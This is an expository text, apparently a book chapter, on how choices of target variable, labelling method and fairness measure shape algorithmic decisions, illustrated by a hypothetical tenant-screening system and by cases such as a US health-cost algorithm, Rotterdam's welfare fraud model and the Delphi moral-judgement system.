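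A stand-in can even move in the opposite direction from the quality it stands for. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that enrolling patients in a treatment programme can raise their medical costs while improving their health. Anyone who used cost to measure illness would conclude that the programme had made them sicker. To correct such an error, an organisation needs a different kind of data, such as the results of medical examinations.

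### Complaints in two kinds of housing

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the firm ignores arrears and labels a tenancy bad if it drew any complaint. The association has two groups of 500 tenants, and 20% of each group are bad tenants. Group A lives in well-spaced houses, where 50% of bad tenants and 5% of good ones draw a complaint. Group B lives in denser housing, where neighbours hear more, so 80% of bad tenants and 15% of good ones draw a complaint.

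| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad tenants who draw a complaint | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Good tenants who draw a complaint | 20 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| Tenants recorded as bad | 70 (14%) | 140 (28%) |
| Share of those recorded as bad who are good tenants | 29% | 43% |

The records make group B look twice as bad as group A, although the two groups behave equally well. Suppose a model predicts complaints perfectly, flagging exactly the 70 tenants in A and the 140 in B who have complaints on record. Measured against those labels, it has no false positives or false negatives in either group, so it would pass any test that compares the groups' error rates. Yet it wrongly flags 5% of the good tenants in A and 15% of those in B. It also misses 50 bad tenants in A but only 20 in B.

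No real model is perfect, and a weaker one could do more damage. If its only feature were the type of housing, its best estimate would be 0.14 for everyone in group A and 0.28 for everyone in group B. With a threshold of 0.2, the association would refuse everyone in group B, including 400 good tenants, and nobody in group A. This supports the view of Coston and colleagues that validity is a prerequisite for fairness, since nobody can tell whether a system treats groups fairly without knowing whether it predicts the right thing.

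The association could correct the group totals if it knew how complaints arise. Let *r* be the recorded rate, *s* the share of bad tenants who draw a complaint, and *f* the share of good tenants who do. The true share of bad tenants is then (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). For group A this is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05), or 20%, and for group B it is (0.28 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), also 20%. But the complaints file contains only *r*. To estimate *s* and *f*, the association would have to send staff to assess a random sample of tenancies in both kinds of housing, using an agreed idea of a good tenant. Even then, the formula would not show which 60 of the 140 people marked in group B had been marked wrongly.

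### Health costs and health needs

The best-known real case of this error is in medical care. US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and use software to find those who need this help most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, studies one widely used product with access to its inputs, target and scores. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, citing The Wall Street Journal, names the seller as Optum.

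The construct was a patient's need for care, and the target variable was total medical costs in the following year. Cost was a reasonable choice because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers keep good cost records, and the programmes aim partly to save money. The software did not use race.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital with their diagnoses, laboratory results and later costs. The software was fair when judged by cost, which it was built to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where enrolment was automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The difference arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of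 chronic illnesses. Possible reasons for the lower costs include trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the enrolment score with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then trained three new models on the same records, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

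| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, with a smaller loss of accuracy in predicting costs. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. The software referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random.

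A count of chronic conditions is also a stand-in. An illness appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so the count probably understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure captures health precisely, which is a reason to compare several targets before choosing one.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the researchers and the company planned to build better health measures into a later version. In 2023 a US government agency published a review of 58 studies, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores,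 2023). Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, uses predicted spending to set its payments to health plans. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two algorithms that aim at fairer spending levels for minority groups, and suggests that such changes need not reduce overall predictive performance.

### How data scientists settle on a target

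Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, whose answers help to explain why poor targets stay in use. They were often flexible about validity but strict about predictive performance. One used an AUC of 0.7 as the cutoff for going ahead with a project. Validity has no comparable number, so it is easier to compromise on. Another interviewee, who wanted to predict the complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney disease because kidney disease was easier to predict. The features already included biological markers closely related to the definition of kidney disease, so part of the model's success may have been circular.

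The interviewee with the 0.7 cutoff had also tried to measure the "academic work ethic" of new university students. This data scientist used a model to predict school grades from standardised test scores, and treated students whose grades fell below the prediction as having a poor work ethic. In effect, this reduces the thick concept "lazy" to the gap between predicted and actual grades. The data scientist had some evidence for the measure, since students with low work-ethic scores seemed more willing to copy homework, and the scores matched later dropout. But a student who worked night shifts throughout school might also have lower grades than her test scores suggest, and might also drop out.

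The interviewees paid attention to such problems. One team abandoned a model for detecting coeliac disease because it had test results only for patients who already looked ill to their doctors. The interviewees were few and came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the interviews cannot show how common any of these practices are.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Organisations could catch some of these errors before they use a model. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test in which the designer names one or more outcomes that the score may properly predict and one that it should not, such as race. The analyst uses some of the data to convert the score into a separate probability for each outcome. For other people in the data, the analyst then measures the gap between each probability and the true outcome,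 and tests whether the gap is larger for the forbidden outcome. If it is, the model passes. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

Coston applied this test to a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, because for 91% of students it predicted race better than any of the permitted outcomes. A version trained to remove information about race also failed.

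The result for race needs careful interpretation because 93% of the students in the data were white. A forecast that gives every student a 93% chance of being white has an average log loss of about 0.25, although it contains no information about any individual. An equally uninformative forecast of above-median grades has a loss of about 0.69. Since grades were hard to predict, even a score with no information about race would have failed. The original model's AUC is stronger evidence against it, because AUC does not depend on group size in this way. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades. The adjusted version's correlation with race was just 0.10, down from 0.39, so it may have failed more because of the makeup of the student body than because of the score itself.

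The perfect complaints model would also have passed the test if the association had listed complaints as a permitted outcome. Coston warns that a model can pass while predicting a poor stand-in, and recommends checking the other parts of validity separately.

### Rotterdam's fraud score

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used machine learning to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally included it, without names or addresses, in a web file of charts it sent.

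Fraud detection was already a sensitive subject in the Netherlands because of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud. One tool for selecting parents was a machine learning model that used their income and whether they were Dutch nationals, although its exact role in the scandal remains unclear.

Rotterdam's model used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, past relationships and language skills. Some were caseworkers' opinions, including comments on the person's appearance. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people by up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and gave them a number based on the answers. The program built the trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by earlier ones, and combined their numbers into a score between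 0 and 1. The city ranked benefit recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest each year. Some only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes. Even small errors could lead to a cut in benefits or a demand for repayment.

The labels came from earlier investigations, which the city had recorded as "yes fraud" or "no fraud". "Yes fraud" covered accidental as well as deliberate breaches of the rules, so a person who misread a form received the same label as one who hid a job. Coston notes that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions similarly treated any inaccuracy in a claim as a stand-in for fraud. Rotterdam replied that it wanted to find changes in people's circumstances quickly, before they received too much or too little money for too long. Accidental errors belong in a target with that purpose, but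 "fraud" is then the wrong name for it, and a letter or phone call would often be a better response than a home search.

The labels also depended on whom the city had chosen to investigate. It had checked some people at random and others because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those picked at random. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880, yet age affected the scores more than any other fact.

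According to the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. If that refers to the share of investigations that found a breach, it would rise from 21% to about 32%, and roughly two thirds of the people investigated would have broken no rule, even by accident. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

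To find out how particular facts affected the scores, the journalists changed everyone's gender to male in one copy of the training data and to female in another. They left everything else alone and ran both copies through the model, so any difference between a person's two scores had to come from the gender entry. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. When the journalists changed all the entries about Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch. The model produced more than five times as many flags when everyone was recorded as a migrant mother as when everyone was recorded as a single Dutch man.

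The method can also separate the effect of one fact from the effects of others that tend to accompany it. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at about 1.7 times the expected rate, but changing only the entry for children produced a factor of 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts about parents, such as their past relationships. Caseworkers were less likely to have recorded a comment on the attitude of people with poor Dutch, and for one of the journalists' typical migrant profiles, the missing comment slightly raised the score.

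The experiment shows how the model used its inputs, but not whether it was wrong about any group. The journalists did not have the labels, so they could not compare error rates or check whether women broke the rules more often than men. They took their high-risk threshold from the unrepresentative training data, although other thresholds gave similar results. Some of the people they constructed were improbable, such as a person over 60 with a small child. They tested only the version of the model in use in 2020 and 2021.

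Rotterdam accepted the general findings and said that its own tests had shown similar bias. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021. It also agreed that language was an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy.

### What remains after deleting a protected attribute

Language was the strongest proxy for ethnicity that the journalists found in the model. About 20 of the 315 inputs measured some aspect of language. A *proxy feature* like this lets a model treat groups differently without any record of who belongs to which group.

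Deleting a feature can leave much of the gap between the association's two groups in place. Suppose the firm deletes the type of housing but keeps the postcode, and 80% of group B and 10% of group A live in one postcode. That postcode contains 400 people from B and 50 from A, so with the earlier complaint rates about 26% of its residents draw a complaint, compared with about 17% elsewhere. A model that uses only the postcode gives group B an average score of about 0.24 and group A about 0.18. About half of the original 14-percentage-point gap remains, and other features, such as the name of the previous landlord, could restore more of it.

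The firm could delete the postcode as well, but some proxy features also carry relevant information. In Rotterdam, a person who reads little Dutch may be more likely to misunderstand a form, so language skills would help to predict a label that includes accidental breaches. They might predict the label much less well if it covered only deliberate fraud. Changing the label may therefore do more good than searching through hundreds of features for proxies to remove.

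Deleting features also doesn't correct a biased target. The US health software never used race, but it still underestimated the needs of Black patients because the bias was in the costs it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues could discover this only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. An organisation that keeps a protected attribute out of its model may still need data on that attribute to check the results for bias.

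### When people adapt to the measure

Even a good stand-in can deteriorate once people have something to gain from it. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

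One cause is gaming, which raises the score without improving the quality it was meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe how some US teachers, whose jobs could depend on their pupils' test results, began to "teach to the test" at the expense of a broader education. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had built an essay-scoring tool that almost never gave the top mark. Some students submitted 30 or more attempts to get it, and probably learned as much about the tool as about writing.

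Suppose that tenants in group A learn that complaints count against them, and that half of the 50 bad tenants who would have drawn a complaint persuade or frighten their neighbours into silence. The association now records 45 tenancies as bad instead of 70. Of those 45, 25 really are bad and 20 are good. Nobody has become a better neighbour, but the recorded rate falls from 14% to 9%, and the board may think that behaviour has improved. The share of recorded tenants who are wrongly marked rises from 29% to 44%.

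Some tenants would respond by turning their music down, which is what the board wants. A measure is more reliable when the easiest way to improve the record is to improve the conduct. Rent payments, for example, are harder to fake than a lack of complaints, although a tenant might take out an expensive loan to pay on time. Staff can also adapt to the measure. A caretaker whose manager praises him for a quiet building has a reason to discourage complaints.

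Keeping the criteria secret would make gaming harder, but it would also harm honest applicants. A better safeguard is to assess a few tenancies at random every year, using evidence from outside the complaints file, and compare the results with the labels. Rotterdam's random investigations served a similar purpose. Without them, the city might have concluded from its training data that half of the people had broken a rule, when the true figure was closer to a fifth.

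## Writing the standard as rules or learning it from human judgements

Staff who assess a random sample of tenancies need a standard to judge them by, and so does any program that judges tenants in their place. The association could write its standard as rules, or it could collect people's judgements of particular tenants and let a program learn the pattern. Researchers in machine ethics have long debated this choice, though mostly about how machines themselves should behave. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, calls an approach *top-down* if an ethical theory or set of principles, such as utilitarianism or the golden rule, controls how the system evaluates each act. In a *bottom-up* approach, the system acquires its standard through learning, development or simulated evolution. A *hybrid* approach combines the two.

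### Three ways to specify a good tenant

To work from the top down, the board would start with a principle, such as "a good tenant meets her obligations and does not harm her neighbours". Its staff would divide this into duties, like paying the rent, keeping the peace and looking after the flat. They would then decide which recorded facts count as a breach of each duty and what should happen when duties conflict. A programmer would turn these decisions into if-then instructions.

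Conflicts are the hardest part of writing the standard as rules. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguish hard constraints, which a system must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. If "no more than three months' arrears" is a hard constraint, the program will reject a tenant who withheld her rent because the heating was broken. If it is soft, someone has to decide how much a broken boiler excuses, because the board's principle doesn't specify an amount. Allen and colleagues add that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and that some may be impossible to compute because an act's consequences have no obvious end.

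*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues that written rules make a machine's behaviour easier to predict and its decisions easier to scrutinise.

In a bottom-up approach, the association would write descriptions of, say, 2,000 past tenancies and ask a panel of people whether each tenant was a good one. The firm would train a model on most of the answers and test it on the rest. Nobody would have to define "good tenant", and the panel could make allowances for the boiler even if nobody had written a rule about boilers. But the model would also learn the panel's prejudices, and it might judge badly in cases unlike any the panel saw. A refused applicant could not find out which principle she had breached, because the model would contain none in readable form. Wallach points out that it is unclear what goal a system should have if it is to evolve its own morality.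 Here, the association would largely set that goal through its choice of panel.

The firm's original design was already a kind of hybrid, since people defined a bad tenancy and a program learned which applicants resembled past bad tenants. A more ambitious hybrid would learn from the panel's judgements and add written limits, such as "never count rent withheld during a dispute over repairs". *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009) finds a similar combination in Aristotle's idea of virtue, because people can describe a virtue such as honesty in words but acquire it through practice.

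Hybrand systems tend to fail where the written rules and the learned score interact. If the score favours an applicant and a rule excludes her, the designers must decide which prevails or pass the case to a person. Colin Allen once drove from Texas to California, and his credit card company's computer flagged his account because it showed no purchases along the way. An employee listened to his explanation and removed the flag. The association would also need someone with time to listen to applicants and override the system when appropriate.

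### Why written rules run out

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. He argued, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarises it, that the rule has a "core of settled meaning", which covers cars, and a "penumbra of doubt", which includes toy cars and bicycles. Hart called this feature of language *open texture*. He thought it an advantage on the whole, because it lets people apply a rule sensibly to cases its drafters did not foresee.

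Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with a case that seems to fall within the core. Suppose someone sets a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. It is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but if the rule exists to keep the park quiet and safe, there is no reason to exclude it. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller wanted to show that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) describes how later lawyers extended the puzzle to ambulances, pushchairs and wheelchairs.

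The association's rule about two upheld complaints has both problems. It is unclear whether a neighbour's note about a crying baby counts as a complaint. Two upheld complaints about a violent former partner shouting at a tenant's door clearly meet the definition, but refusing her a home because of them would probably not serve any purpose the board had. A housing officer could notice either problem, but a program needs a number of complaints for every tenant, so whoever enters that number has already interpreted the rule.

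*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) applies Hart's example to AI and notes that the difficulty is much worse for abstract terms such as "justice" or "helpfulness" than for "vehicle". It proposes using precedent as a remedy. If the association kept a file of borderline cases and the reasons for each decision, staff could treat later cases consistently, and applicants could predict the outcome better than from the rule alone.

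Language models can now read a rule in plain English, so nobody has to translate it into code first. Some US judges already consult them about the meaning of contested words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about "landscaping" and "physically restrained", and that supporters of the practice hope it will make interpretation more consistent.

But different models can interpret the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested five models on 56 rules of conduct for AI systems, and for many of the rules the models disagreed about which scenarios complied. Most tended to read the rules broadly, but to read one about being "ethical and moral" more narrowly. *Speaking of Language* (2026) found that leading models' readings of legal terms partly match people's, but that a model which has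 to answer yes or no can still give an implausible answer. By choosing a model, the association would also be choosing an interpretation of its rules, perhaps without realising it.

### Judging facts and judging violations

One compromise is to ask people only for facts and let a computer apply the rule. For example, caretakers would report whether a tenant played music after eleven or left rubbish in the hallway, and the program would decide whether she had broken the rules. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same results as asking people directly whether someone broke the rule.

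They invented four codes. Each listed three features, and an item violated the code if it had any of them.

| Code | Features that violate it | Extra violations found through facts |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
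| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; aggressive in appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about personal characteristics such as race; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled every item in each condition. In the *descriptive* condition, labellers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. If a labeller reported at least one feature, the researchers counted that as a violation. In the *normative* condition, labellers read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then picked out the features that justified their answer. Nobody worked in more than one condition for the same code. In total, 3,373 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

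The fact-based route produced more violations under all four codes, although both routes should logically lead to the same verdicts. For 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to say that the feature was present. Differences on some individual items were larger than the averages suggest. The two routes gave significantly different verdicts on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, rising to 63% among meals whose factual labels were in dispute.

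The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, treating people's direct verdicts as correct. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and wrongly found violations more often. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20–40% label noise (wrong labels) or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For comments, training on direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with only 2.1% from switching to a larger model. The researchers paid less than $24,000 before tax for the labels in all four settings, so an organisation that commissions a scoring system could probably afford to ask people for direct verdicts.

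"Accurate" here means that a model agrees with the direct verdicts of people who saw the rule. Those verdicts may be too lenient, as a strict landlord could argue. But if the association wants to automate its officers' judgement and trains the system on facts alone, the results suggest that the system may be harsher than the officers.

### Why people go easier when they judge

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they pass judgement, because a mistaken verdict could harm somebody, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. The decision rule behind the association's threshold shows how this could happen. Suppose a labeller thinks there is a 60% chance that a dog counts as large. If she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, her threshold is 50% and she will call the dog large. If she is judging whether the dog breaks a rule, and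 considers a false accusation twice as bad as a missed violation, her threshold is 2 / (2 + 1), or about 67%, and she will find no violation.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, and one result fits it poorly. If labellers were trying to avoid harming people, the gap should arguably have been widest for clothing, because those photographs showed people. It was wider for meals and dogs, though that may be because the features in those codes were vaguer.

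Part of the gap may also arise because the fact-based method counts an item as a violation if any one of three features is reported. If a labeller wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of items with none of the three features (1 − 0.95³) are counted as violations. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since people also reported most of the individual features less often when they knew the rule.

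The researchers checked several other explanations for the gap. They told a third group of labellers about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, but did not show them the rule. This group's answers still differed significantly from the direct verdicts. Neither the wording of the question ("complied" or "violated") nor the order in which labellers gave the facts and the verdict made a significant difference. The gap also remained when the researchers controlled for labellers' demographics.

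The experiment has limits as a guide to judging tenants. All the labellers were crowd workers in the United States or Canada. The researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap might be smaller in a more ordinary sample. They also deliberately left out any feature that depends on a person's intentions, which are often central to judging a tenant. Someone who withholds rent over a broken boiler differs from someone who gambles it away. The experiment is good evidence that the wording of the question affects the labels, but we cannot use it to predict how much harsher a tenant score would become.

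### Rules and newer language models

The models in that experiment were small and learned from thousands of labels. A current language model can apply a rule without such training. Later studies have tested how language models do this, but they did not repeat the experiment's comparison. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) used cases such as a ban on shoes in an apartment, introduced to keep the floor clean. The wording and purpose of such a rule conflict if, for example, a visitor wears spotless new shoes. The models weighed wording and purpose much as people did, but their answers varied less than those of a comparable group of people.

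Professional judges may depart from the rules more often than language models do. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, while judges did so in 52%. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party. A perfect score is an advantage if the rule is sound and complete, but it is less reassuring in the case of the broken boiler, where the board might want an officer to depart from the rule.

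A model's verdict on a rule can also depend on which other rules it reads. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asked models whether scenarios violated particular rules, including those in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, verdicts changed significantly when the model read the rule as part of the full set rather than alone. Almost all of these changes were towards leniency. If the association tested its rules one at a time and then gave the model the whole tenancy handbook, the model might refuse fewer people than the tests had suggested.

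In other settings, models seem to predict more punishment than people do. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models overestimated how much anger or contempt observers would feel towards someone who broke a social norm. The models also had difficulty predicting that the most common response is to do nothing. An association that wanted to replace its human panel with a language model would therefore need to compare their labels on real cases first.

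### Delphi

The best-known attempt to learn morality from the bottom up is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released as a public demonstration in October 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, describes the system and two later variants.

The researchers built Delphi by taking a language model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions and training it further on 1.7 million moral judgements. They compiled these judgements, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank, from existing datasets. The contributors to those datasets were mostly educated, white American crowd workers. A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a short verdict. For example, it calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

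Delphi's verdicts agreed with crowd workers' judgements on 92.8% of a sample of unseen examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. These figures measure agreement with people much like those who supplied the training data, about similar situations. Delphi did worse on customs from other cultures. For example, it said that eating with the left hand in India was normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

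Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi with about 8,000 statements that combined human rights with different groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people. The wording accounts for some of this, since a person might deny that poor people "have" a right because it is often ignored in practice. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Still, a landlord would have reason to worry about using a system that rejected statements of rights most often when they concerned poor and homeless people.

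The researchers then built two variants, Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid. For Delphi+, they collected new judgements on queries from the public demonstration, many about race, gender and other identities, and added them to the training data. This reduced the rejected statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. Delphi-Hybrid breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each, and adds verdicts from ten written moral rules such as "do not kill". It then looks for the overall judgement that leaves the fewest contradictions. This was meant to avoid mistakes that people rarely make, such as excusing genocide because it creates jobs. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on deliberately difficult cases and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

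### Whether an average can be a moral standard

Delphi's critics thought that better accuracy would not solve the main problem. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) contrast moral judgement with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close because the ox had a true weight and people's errors cancelled out. They argue that moral questions have no answer that anyone can measure, so an average shows only what the people sampled think. In parts of Europe, a majority holds hostile views about Roma people, and a model that learned those views accurately would still make wrong moral judgements.

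They also object to the claim that Delphi merely describes people's opinions. A survey might report that 70% of respondents disapprove of an act, but Delphi returns the verdict that the act "is wrong", which is itself a moral judgement. Conflicting answers are useful in a survey, but a system that returns one verdict has to suppress some of them. Some of the training judgements may also not be moral. Delphi labels drinking soy milk "bad" for a person with a soy allergy, which is sensible health advice, not a criticism of her character.

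In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that they released the judgements without endorsing them, and that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions. They defend the bottom-up method by citing John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could look for general patterns in many people's considered moral judgements. Rawls later added that principles of justice should in turn correct those judgements, a process called *reflective equilibrium*. The researchers present their hybrids as a step towards this. They also argue that learning from many people leaves less room for the designers' own values, and that human moral systems have enough in common for machines to learn some shared norms.

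This answers part of the criticism. Delphi can be useful evidence about what a group of Americans believes, and written principles can correct some of its worst mistakes. But someone has to choose those principles, so the designers' values decide the cases where the principles overrule the crowd. A disclaimer also has little effect once an organisation acts on the output. If the association refused every applicant that such a model labelled "bad", it would be using a description of public opinion as its policy.

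Current language models can acquire moral concepts without being trained on a special collection of moral judgements. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models and found that internal distinctions between care, fairness, loyalty and other moral concerns emerged during general training on text. The models' verdicts can still differ from the public's. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that more capable models were further from the ratings of a representative US sample. Agreement with people is also a limited test of moral competence. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' ethics and criticised the field for concentrating on whether models match human verdicts on carefully chosen scenarios.

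### What happens to minority views

Before training, developers often merge several people's labels by majority vote, so that each case has one answer. This works well if people disagree because some were careless, but if they disagree because their values differ, the majority's view can replace the minority's in every case.

Suppose four fifths of the association's panel live in small households and one fifth in large families. The panel judges a tenant who has twenty relatives to lunch every Sunday. Of the members from small households, 70% call her a bad tenant, but only 5% of those from large families do. Overall, 57% of the panel call her bad (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 5%), so a majority vote labels her "bad". Every such tenant would get that label, although 43% of the individual judgements were favourable. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would be scored as 100% accurate, but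 it would disagree with 95% of the panel members from large families.

With small panels, the verdict depends partly on luck. If the association picks three people at random for each case, about half the panels will include nobody from a large family, and about 60% will condemn the tenant. With 101 people on each panel, about 92% will condemn the tenant. Hiring more labellers therefore makes the verdicts more consistent, but it also means the minority loses more often.

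The simplest alternative is to keep all the answers. Balagopalan and colleagues used each of the 20 labels per item as a separate training example, so their models could learn which items people disagreed about. From a score of 0.57, the association could at least tell that the Sunday lunches are controversial, though not who disagrees with whom. It could then automate only the cases on which nearly everyone agrees.

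To preserve that information, developers can train a model to predict each labeller's answer separately, as Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues proposed in 2022. In the same year, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced "jury learning", in which the user chooses a mix of people and the model predicts how such a jury would vote. The association could then see that a jury drawn equally from both kinds of household would cast only about 38% of its votes against the tenant on average, so most such juries would not condemn her. It would still have to choose which jury to use, and it would have to do so openly. These methods need many labels from each person or group and may require the association to store sensitive facts about its labellers.

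The association could also decide whether a weekly family lunch counts against a tenant before anyone labels a case, and put the answer in the labelling guidelines. Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguish this approach, in which everyone applies one written view, from labelling that records the variety of people's beliefs. The labels would no longer show any disagreement about the lunch, but people from large families could read the guidelines and object to them before the model is trained.

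### Explaining the reasons for rules

Two leading AI developers have recently moved away from plain lists of rules in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions do not cover, which is close to Hart's point about rules. Both companies set fixed limits and expect the model to reason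 within them.

Both documents govern a model's own conduct, and neither defines a good person. If the association asked Claude to rank its applicants, the constitution would guide Claude on whether to help and how honestly to report the results, but not on how many months of arrears make someone a bad tenant.

The association could still explain its own rules in the same way. If the handbook stated only that three months' arrears counts as a bad tenancy, an officer or a language model would have little basis for excusing the tenant with the broken boiler. If it also explained that the rule exists to identify people unlikely to pay what they owe, either could see that she had the money and withheld it for a different reason.

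## How errors fall unequally on groups

Even with well-explained rules and careful labels, the association's score will misjudge some applicants. If it misjudges members of one ethnic group more often than members of another, the first group has a further reason to object. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure such differences, and a system that looks fair by one measure often looks unfair by another.

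### What each measure compares

| Measure | What must be equal between groups | Moral claim |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of people flagged | Groups should bear the burden in proportion to their size |
| Equal false positive rates | Among people who lack the property, the share wrongly flagged | People who have done nothing wrong should run the same risk, whatever their group |
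| Equal false discovery rates | Among flagged people, the share flagged wrongly | A flag should be equally strong evidence against anyone |
| Calibration | Among people with the same score, the share who have the property (which should also match the score) | A score should mean the same thing for everyone |

Statistical parity requires a system to flag each group at the same rate, whether or not the flags are correct. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, point out that enforcing it treats the groups as equally deserving on average, whatever their members' true outcomes. That may suit a benefit to which everyone has an equal claim. It is a poor fit where the rates of true outcomes differ between groups, because even a system that predicted every outcome correctly would violate it.

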